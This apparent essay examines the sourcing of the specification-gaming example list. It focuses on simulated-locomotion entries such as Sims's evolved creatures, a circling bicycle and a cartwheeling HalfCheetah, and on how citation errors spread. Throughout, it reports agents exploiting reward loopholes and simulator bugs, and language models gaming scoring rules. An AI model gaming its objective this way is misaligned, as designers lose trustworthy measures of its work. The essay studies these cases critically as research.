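The list has no entry for one claim about walkers in Branwen's essay. Branwen quotes Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, recalling that early walking machines evolved on the company's Connection Machine exploited "an obscure round-off error in the floating-point unit". Branwen treats this as a case of what Sims had warned about. That may well be right, since Sims worked at the company, but Hillis names neither a researcher nor a creature in the quotation. If he meant Sims's creatures, this would be a simulator exploit separate from the twitching and the clapping.

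Krakovna merged these sources with the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Alex Irpan's blog post, examples from Catherine Olsson and several others. The list had 30 examples when it launched. By the time Krakovna wrote a review of the project, people had contributed another 20 through the form. In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

The list then nearly stopped growing, as far as the stored copy shows. The copy has 62 entries, only about two more than the list had in April 2020, and only one entry, the cartwheeling HalfCheetah, cites a source from after 2019. The copy gives no export date, so the spreadsheet itself may have had a few more entries.

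The list has nonetheless become the standard reference. Armstrong's follow-up post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, directs readers to it as a centralised collection. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is mostly about recent, much more capable models, but still points to examples that DeepMind researchers chronicled when it describes the early cases.

### What gets in, and who checks it

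A behaviour qualifies for the list if it satisfies the stated objective but fails to do what the designer intended. Krakovna wanted clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

That should exclude local optima, which may be why the list omits Irpan's HalfCheetah on its back. The list takes two other examples from the same blog post, one of them the robot arm that tipped over a red block. It leaves out the three anecdotes Irpan had only heard from other people.

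Some entries fit the rule less clearly. The hopping in the Learning to Run contest was probably a local optimum, at least in the smaller contest for which there are scores. Another entry describes neural networks that sorted edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by exploiting the alternating order of the examples. This looks much like the mascara case, which isn't in the list.

Krakovna describes the work as putting the examples into a common format, clarifying or shortening some summaries, and deciding whether each case fits the definition. The people who submitted cases and those who made the earlier lists did the harder work of finding and summarising them. When the list had 50 examples, Krakovna estimated having spent about ten hours on the project, or about 12 minutes per example. That is long enough to judge a summary against a definition, but often too short to find the relevant sentence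 in a conference paper.

The work Krakovna describes doesn't include checking the summaries against their original sources. Some users assume the examples have been checked more thoroughly than this. One was pleased to have a stock of cases that they knew had actually happened.

Wrong details in the list matter more for some uses than for others. Krakovna has used the list to persuade people that badly specified objectives are a general problem. People who see one example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, but this reply is much less convincing against 50 examples. The argument needs many real cases, but a few wrong details would not undermine it. Someone who wants to recreate a gait or cite its original paper needs those details to be right.

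Krakovna also used the examples in research to distinguish mistakes in designing a reward from mistakes in implementing it. A boat that circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing its race is an example of a design mistake, and a game-playing agent that triggers a bug worth millions of points is an example of an implementation mistake. This distinction is close to the one between a reward loophole and a simulator exploit, but the stored copy of the list has no column for it.

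### Two columns for sources

The spreadsheet has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, "Source / Credit", and a link for the credit. The original source is supposed to be the work in which the behaviour arose, while the credit goes to the person or page that supplied the example.

All 62 entries link to an original source, and 54 also credit whoever supplied the example, though four of those credits are just "Anonymous form submission".

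Listing a story's original source separately from the source that supplied it is very useful when the original turns out not to contain the story. For the twitching swimmers, the original source is Sims's 1994 paper, which doesn't mention twitching, and the supplier is the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which describes it. A reader who follows both links can discover this in a few minutes. The story would look like an invention if the list linked only to Sims, and readers would have no direct route to his description of the creatures if it linked only to the collection.

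The stored copy has no columns for learning method, software version, seed, or whether anyone has checked the entry against its source. Another version, which states the intended and misspecified goals separately, also labels entries by type of algorithm, such as "Reinforcement learning" for the boat.

### The eleven movement entries

The table compares the movement entries with the evidence behind them. The third column gives the earliest known account of each story, and the last shows whether the claim is known to appear in the source the entry links as the original.

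| Entry | Method stated in the list | Earliest known account | Supplier | Video or image | Claim in the linked source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | none | Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998 | Gwern Branwen | none | probably, but with the circles elsewhere |
| Evolved creatures: clapping | evolution | Witham's post, 1997 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | none | no |
| Evolved creatures: falling | evolution | Sims's paper, 1994 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | video | in part |
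| Evolved creatures: floor collisions | evolution | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | still image | unconfirmed |
| Evolved creatures: pole vaulting | evolution | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | video | unconfirmed |
| Evolved creatures: self-intersection | evolution | Code Bullet's video, 2019 | Peter Cherepanov | video | the slide, yes; its cause, unconfirmed |
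| Evolved creatures: twitching | evolution | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Lehman and colleagues | none | no |
| Half Cheetah spinning | reinforcement learning | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Nathan Lambert | video | yes |
| Long legs | reinforcement learning | Ha, 2018 | Rohin Shah | none | yes, nearly |
| Minitaur | evolution | Ha, 2017 | Gwern Branwen; Catherine Olsson | animation | yes, except for the "leg joint" |
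| Running gaits | none | conference talks, 2017 | conference talks | video | unconfirmed |

Seven of the eleven entries state or imply that the behaviour evolved, and only two call it reinforcement learning. The other two have no label but belong mainly to reinforcement learning, since the bicycle used it and the running contest was designed for it. Anyone citing the list as evidence of what reinforcement learning does to simulated bodies can therefore rely on at most four entries, or five if Code Bullet's walker, whose learning method is uncertain, also used it.

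The three entries about Sims also give the original source as "Evolved Virtual Creatures", his short film, but link to his SIGGRAPH paper, "Evolving Virtual Creatures". A reader who searches for the title given will find the film instead of the paper. The paper supports only the falling story, but it doesn't describe a run that tall creatures won.

The entries for floor collisions and pole vaulting link to papers about the systems that bred the creatures. Lehman and colleagues tell both stories and cite those papers, but the citations don't show that the papers contain the stories. The twitching example is a reason not to assume they do, because Lehman and colleagues cite Sims's papers for that as well.

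Five of the eleven movement entries came through Lehman and colleagues. They are separate stories from three different groups of researchers, despite the shared source. But if the selection favoured neat explanations, it would have affected nearly half of the movement entries.

Only some of the entries have videos. Those for falling and pole vaulting are in the same YouTube playlist, which presumably accompanies the collection. The twitching and clapping entries have no video, though one would at least show readers how the creatures moved. The long-legged walker's entry has no video either, but it links to the web version of Ha's paper.

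### Where did the bicycle circle?

The bicycle is the oldest reinforcement learning case among the eleven, and its entry is probably wrong about where the bicycle circled. According to the entry, the agent earned reward for not falling over and for making progress towards a goal, with no punishment for moving away from it. It learned to "circle around the goal in a physically stable loop". The forum thread describes the same fault in the reward, but places the bicycle's tiny circles "near the start state".

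The list credits Branwen, whose essay has the same sentence except for the capital letter at the start. So the mistake, if it is one, was probably already in the essay when Krakovna copied the example.

Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, a method that learns how good an action is from the reward that follows and from what the agent does next, to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their abstract doesn't mention circles. As readers remember it, the paper places the circles around the starting point, which agrees with the thread. The list gives no page number, so anyone who wants to correct the entry has to search the nine-page paper for the sentence.

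The reward, at least as both retellings describe it, also favours the starting point. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it gets further away. If it rides in a circle of radius $R$ whose centre is at a distance $D$ from the goal, each lap earns

$$\text{reward per lap} = (\text{furthest distance}) - (\text{closest distance}) = 2\min(R, D)$$

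because the bicycle approaches the goal for half of the lap and retreats for free during the other half. With a made-up radius of 10 metres, the rewards are:

| Centre of the circle | Closest to the goal | Furthest from the goal | Points per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start, 1,000 m from the goal | 990 m | 1,010 m | 20 |
| a point 15 m from the goal | 5 m | 25 m | 20 |
| a point 5 m from the goal | 5 m | 15 m | 10 |
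| the goal itself | 10 m | 10 m | 0 |

A bicycle riding in a circle centered on the goal never gets any closer to it, so it earns nothing for progress. The entry's explanation therefore doesn't fit its own description of the path very well. A lopsided loop around the goal would still earn something, and a circle beside the goal would earn as much as one at the start. The result would also change if the reward depended on the bicycle's direction instead of its distance from the goal. The list's version is thus less likely, but still possible.

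How an agent learns to cycle is another reason to expect circles near the start. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing task in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and its only feedback was a punishment when it fell. After every fall, it started again from the same place. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents needed about 500 attempts before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

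Randløv's article doesn't include the goal task, so it can't settle the question directly. But if the goal task also restarted the bicycle in one place, an agent that was still learning would have spent nearly all its time close to that place. It could have learned to circle there long before it had seen the goal. To circle the goal, it would first have to get there, which is what the designers wanted it to learn.

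The "physically stable" part of the entry is plausible in either place. A bicycle that leans slightly into a turn can hold a steady circle. At 10 kilometres per hour and a radius of 10 metres, the lean is only about 4.5°. Circling would have kept the bicycle upright, as required, while also earning points for progress.

#### Loophole or local optimum?

In the same example, riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, plus any bonus for arriving. Fifty laps around the start also earn 1,000 points and take about 19 minutes. If the attempt lasts long enough and the bonus is small, circling eventually earns more. This is a reward loophole, so a better learning algorithm would only make the bicycle circle more reliably.

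But the straight ride earns points about three times as fast. One lap is $2\pi R$ metres long and earns $2R$ points, so circling earns $1/\pi$, or 0.32, points per metre, compared with 1 for riding straight at the goal. Most reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, and with a heavy enough discount the straight ride would score higher overall. Circling would then be a local optimum made attractive by the loophole. Neither the list nor the thread gives the discount, the length of an attempt or the bonus for reaching the goal, so readers can't tell from them whether circling was only a local optimum or the highest-scoring behaviour.

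The usual repair is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$, the total progress reward over $T$ steps (without a discount) becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t-d_{t+1}) = d_0-d_T$$

The intermediate distances cancel out, so any path that ends where it started earns zero reward, and riding in circles no longer gains the agent anything. Researchers call such a reward potential-based, because it depends only on the change in some measure of how promising the agent's situation is. Krakovna and colleagues warn that extra rewards along the way that are not potential-based can change which behaviour is best. They use the boat race as their example, but the bicycle would illustrate the problem equally well.

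### When the list records a doubt

The error in the bicycle's location is easy to investigate because the list links to the paper and names Branwen as the supplier. The tank story never had a comparable record. Even when someone cited a source for it, Branwen found that the citation always led back to another retelling.

One entry in the list also includes a note questioning its explanation. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge made a key reappear, which the entry describes as exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game. A note in brackets adds that this may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug, and links to a discussion. The original claim is still there, so readers can compare the two explanations and look into the disagreement themselves.

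More than a dozen descriptions also quote the people who ran the experiment or reported the behaviour. For instance, the entry about a text generator that began to produce obscenities quotes the researchers' explanation of how a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The eleven movement entries contain no such quotations, apart from three words about the HalfCheetah's forward velocity.

The doubts about Elite Dangerous and the bicycle could each go in a note like the one about the key. The bicycle note would only need to quote the sentence in which Randløv and Alstrøm describe the circles and give its page number.

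## How errors enter when a report is retold

The bicycle that probably circled the wrong point is an error in one detail. Other errors follow patterns that recur from story to story:

| Change in retelling | Example |
|---|---|
| A collection replaces the original as the source | A web explainer refers readers to DeepMind's blog post for the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The experiment comes from a 2017 paper. |
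| A famous laboratory replaces an obscure author | Code Bullet's sliding walker appears in DeepMind's post, and an online copy of the post leaves out Code Bullet's name. |
| Evolution becomes reinforcement learning | The same walker probably evolved, but the post uses it in a discussion of reinforcement learning. |
| A guess becomes a diagnosis | The post presents the walker's slide as the result of simulator bugs, although nobody has published a test of the cause. |
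| One run becomes a tendency | The list's entry on the cartwheeling HalfCheetah describes what the algorithm does. Only some of the tuned agents cartwheeled. |
| A local optimum becomes a hack | Alex Irpan used the HalfCheetah on its back as an example of training that gets stuck. It is easy to retell as reward hacking. |

Some of these changes are incomplete. For instance, no known account says outright that DeepMind built the walker. The changes can all happen without dishonesty, because they make a story shorter and a sentence reads just as well without "probably" or "in some runs".

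### Do writers read what they cite?

A writer who goes back to the original can catch most of these changes. In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how many writers read the original. In *Read before you cite!*, they studied misprints in 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. They found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. They reasoned that anyone who repeats a misprint has copied the reference from another paper's list.

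If the 45 people who first made each misprint had all read the paper, and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers $R$ would be

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

where $D$ is the number of different misprints and $T$ the total. Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a fuller model, in which some of the people who copied a reference also added misprints of their own. It gave between 17% and 22%, depending on the assumptions, so they settled on about 20%. In a follow-up on twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2004), in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, concluded that writers copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' lists.

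They put the odds of two people making the same slip in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. That is too low if only one digit is wrong, because there are then just 36 possible results (four positions and nine wrong digits for each). Coincidence could explain some of the misprints that appeared two or three times, which would mean more readers than they estimated, but it can't plausibly explain 78 copies.

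CITP Blog's *Sloppy Science* makes a more basic objection, that it is a fallacy to conclude that someone hasn't read a paper because they copied the reference to it. A physicist might read the paper in a library and later copy the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury had already argued that such cases must be rare, because before the internet it took about as much effort to copy a reference as to type one from the original. They also counted as a reader anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source, such as a reliable database.

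Others accepted the general idea but not the figure of 80% non-readers. ORI (2003), a research integrity newsletter, reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share of readers at 50%. Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post named after the paper, thought the conclusion might be right but some of the equations needed changing. Gwern Branwen, in the essay *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, also considers 80% too high. The essay describes an earlier study of 148 papers that cited both a 1975 textbook and an article whose title the textbook had got wrong. Of those papers, 23% repeated the wrong title.

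All these estimates depend on visible mistakes, which were in fewer than 5% of the citations that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. Reference software now fills in the correct details automatically, so a similar study today would miss much of the copying. For example, it would miss someone who copied the list's link to Sims's 1994 paper as the source for the twitching swimmers, because the citation details would be correct even though the paper doesn't mention twitching.

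### References that don't support the claim

Ole Bjørn Rekdal's 2014 paper "Academic urban legends" is about this kind of error. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) reuses its main example. In that example, a 1995 medical article blamed spinach's reputation for iron on a misplaced decimal point and cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Hamblin gave no source, names or dates for the decimal error, so the reference can't be followed any further. The 1995 article also added several errors when it repeated his account.

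Many later books and articles repeated the story. A writer could cite several of them together and make the claim look well supported, though all of them went back to the same sentence in Hamblin. The case shows how this happens, but not how often, because it is a single story that caught the investigator's attention.

The debunking has also changed in retelling. According to the Norwegian article, nobody has documented the decimal error. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), summarising Rekdal's paper, went further: "There is no decimal error to be debunked." *The wrong old narrative* later identified a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, but it concerned the iron in dried peas and beans. It suggests that the researcher Arnold Bender combined this with other memories and so started the spinach story in the 1970s. The Norwegian article's claim is still a fair criticism of Hamblin,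 but The Scholarly Kitchen's now needs a qualification.

Publishing a correction may not stop an error from spreading. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. An unsupported claim can also be repeated many times before anyone finds its source. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the planet lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in the popular media, sometimes with a different number or context.

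A recent case from psychology closely resembles the story of the twitching swimmers. In *Telephone Games*, Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026) traced a popular formula that combines the speed and accuracy of people's answers into one score. Nineteen papers in 2023 cited a 1978 book chapter for this kind of score, but it isn't there. The formula appears in a 1983 book by the same authors, who used it only as an illustration. Even the chapter's first author later credited the formula to the wrong work. People can be mistaken about their own publications, which is a reason for some caution about recollections such as Sims's.

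### How often medical papers misreport their sources

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim with a reference, not just words in quotation marks. About 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% had major errors, where the source seriously conflicts with the claim or doesn't support it at all.

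The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a higher rate than the newer review, 25.4%, but the two reviews counted differently. Some studies report only how many references they checked, and a paper often uses the same reference more than once, so for the newer review Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of quotations. When they applied this method to the studies in their earlier review, they got 17.0%.

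The results also vary widely. The 95% prediction interval, a range for the rate in a new study of the same kind, runs from 5% to 46%. The rate can depend heavily on which work is cited. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that 70% of citations of one folic acid paper were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% for 19 other papers from the same laboratory.

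The medical average may not apply to exploit gaits. Most of the quotations behind it came from peer-reviewed research articles, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web, where many gait stories circulate without an editor. Gait stories also spread partly because they are funny, which favours the funniest versions. Both factors could make the error rate for gait stories higher than the medical average. Video could lower it, because many of these stories come with a clip, and a reader can check in seconds whether a cheetah is on its back.

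Studies also define citation errors differently. Many of the medical studies count it as an error to cite a review for somebody else's finding, even if the finding is correct. By that standard, citing the crowd-sourced list for Ha's Minitaur is an error even if the paper gets the details right. In ecology, *MyCites* describes a study of 306 citations in which 7.2% had no support in the cited article. In another 11.1%, the article was also open to other interpretations, including the opposite one.

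### A simple model of retelling

If each retelling independently has a 15% chance of introducing an error, and nobody corrects earlier errors, the chance that an account is still intact after $n$ retellings is $0.85^n$. That is 85% after one retelling, 72% after two, 61% after three and 52% after four.

Now suppose the fourth writer works from the original instead of the third account. The fourth account has then had only one opportunity to go wrong, so it is intact 85% of the time instead of 52%. A fifth account copied from it is intact 72% of the time instead of 44%.

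More generally, if each writer returns to the original with probability $q$, the chance that account $n$ is intact is

$$I_n = 0.85\,\bigl[q + (1-q)\,I_{n-1}\bigr], \qquad I_0 = 1$$

| Writers who return to the original | Intact after 4 retellings | Intact after 10 | Intact in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 63% | 54% | 53% |
| 50% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| all | 85% | 85% | 85% |

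Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only a fifth of writers read the original. Even at that rate, about half of the accounts stay intact, no matter how many times the report is retold.

Retellings often branch from a shared source instead of following a single chain. If 100 writers copy the same wrong list entry, all 100 start with the same error, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond the entry itself. The Scholarly Kitchen describes a study by Steven Greenberg that found this pattern in neurology. Citations drifted from the primary evidence towards secondary works, which became the main authorities and often amplified or distorted the findings. Reports of exploit gaits rely on the crowd-sourced list in a similar way. Correcting an entry there is therefore an efficient way to fix errors, because everyone who copies it afterwards gets the corrected version.

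The model applies only when there is an original to return to. There isn't one for the three anecdotes that Irpan heard from other researchers, because he doesn't name the researchers.

### Tracing the neural-network tank

Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is a good example of how to look for the original of a story when nobody knows what it is. It collects versions of the tank story from books, lectures, forums and news articles, and arranges them by date. The versions differ even on the misleading clue, which is sunny or cloudy weather in some, and shadows or differently developed film in others. The researchers discover the problem within hours, in later tests, or when robot tanks start firing on overcast days, depending on the version.

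Branwen then followed the references back to fairly recent works, such as those of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who gave no source. Dreyfus published two versions of the story in 1992, an article with Stuart Dreyfus that introduces it as a "legend" and a book that leaves out that word. Jeff Kaufman noticed this change and also looked for the original experiment. In *Detecting Tanks*, he considered a well-known set of tank images but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

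The best candidate for a real experiment behind the story was a 1962–63 project at Philco-Ford that trained a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, one of the researchers, recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his account nor the team's 1964 paper mentions a failure. The team also removed differences in overall brightness from the images, so the system probably couldn't have made the mistake in the story.

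The story could have started from Edward Fredkin's suggestion about brightness, without such a failure. When Fredkin recalled the suggestion in a 2013 email, he didn't say that anyone had tested it. Branwen infers that Fredkin was responding to a talk about the Philco-Ford work. This is plausible but still a guess.

Branwen also explains that a true story can usually be traced through a reference or two to an obscure original, which often differs from the popular version but is still recognisable. A report by the original team that described a failure on new photos and traced it to brightness would have been enough to confirm the tank story. A first-hand account of the failure from a named team member would have been weaker evidence. Kanal was in a position to give such an account, but he described a success.

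Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, told two stories in 2011 that show the difference between a first-hand account and one without a source. In the first, a friend's machine seemed to distinguish Bach's music from students' exercises. Minsky, who had seen the data himself, noticed that the machine could have done so from the notes in one corner of the page. In the second, a machine learned to find tanks "at one of our research institutions", but Minsky named no person, place or date.

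The case against the tank story is slightly incomplete because some reports are classified, but Branwen argues that after half a century a real failure would probably have left some other trace, such as a declassified report or a related project.

Even Branwen's careful essay repeats a doubtful detail about gaits, that Sims's creatures could exploit inexact conservation of momentum by evolving "paddles". Sims's own paper mentions paddles only on ordinary swimmers. The detail resembles Katherine Hayles's version of the clapping story, and may have come from her, since Branwen quotes her on the tank story elsewhere in the essay.

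### How recent work cites exploit gaits

Recent works often cite a collection for the general problem without describing a particular gait. In a small sample of five works from 2026, four do this: *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *SpecBench*, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which is about language models. All four cite work by Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues, which is reasonable for showing that specification gaming exists. The sample isn't random, so it can't show how common the practice is.

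Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite the DeepMind post for the claim that reinforcement learning agents *commonly* exploit flawed scoring rules during training. This may be true, but about 60 selected examples can't establish it, because nobody knows how many runs without exploits were left out. The mistake matters less because the paper's argument relies on the researchers' own measurements of how often language models exploited such rules in eight settings.

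Where possible, the fifth work, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, cites both the original source and the collection that retold it. One of its anecdotes is about a humanoid that learned to walk without using its feet. One measurement was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and a value of zero had seemed impossible. The heading names the source, a 2024 paper by Batra and colleagues. The text then compares the humanoid with a six-legged robot that flipped upside down and moved without touching its feet to the ground. It cites both the 2015 paper by Cully and colleagues and the later collection by Lehman and colleagues for that story.

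Reference databases can make a story look like an event. In the AI Incident Database, *Report 422* is Branwen's essay on the tank legend, filed under Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The report's title includes "Urban Legend", but someone who counts incidents without opening the reports could include an event that probably never happened.

Machine-written summaries could make retelling errors more or less common. Baethge and Jergas expect that AI could help detect quotation errors but could also repeat those already in print. A program that summarises only DeepMind's post will miss the Box2D engine and the clipping legs, which are in the list's entry on the walker but not in the post. A program that follows the links could compare the two accounts in seconds. The copy of the post in which the walker "locks" its legs together may be a machine's mistake, but a single example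 is weak evidence about current AI systems.

### When a wrong credit matters

Neil Fraser retold the tank story in 1998 and added, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter." He thought it illustrated a real problem with neural networks. This defence is stronger for most exploit gaits, because someone saw them happen. If the aim is to convince a designer that an agent can exploit a carelessly designed reward, it makes little difference whether Code Bullet or DeepMind built the walker.

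Errors in retelling matter when somebody has to act on the details. A lecturer who presents Irpan's upside-down HalfCheetah as a reward hack may lead students to rewrite the reward, although Plappert and colleagues solved the problem with better exploration. Errors also distort counts. The list credits one of David Ha's robots to "Otoro" and another to "Ha", so someone counting independent researchers could count him twice.

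Branwen objects to Fraser's view because people who build tools for diagnosing neural networks need real failures to test them on. In one popular example, a network distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow. A 2017 article presented it as a network that had learned incorrectly, but the researchers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. The example is useful for testing an explanation tool, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen by accident.

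Little firm evidence shows how much harm quotation errors do. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the paper containing them, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible.

Crediting the wrong source also makes the other errors harder to correct. A reader who doubts that the walker's legs really did "hook" together can check Code Bullet's video, but one who thinks DeepMind ran the experiment could search DeepMind's papers, find nothing, and conclude that somebody made the story up.
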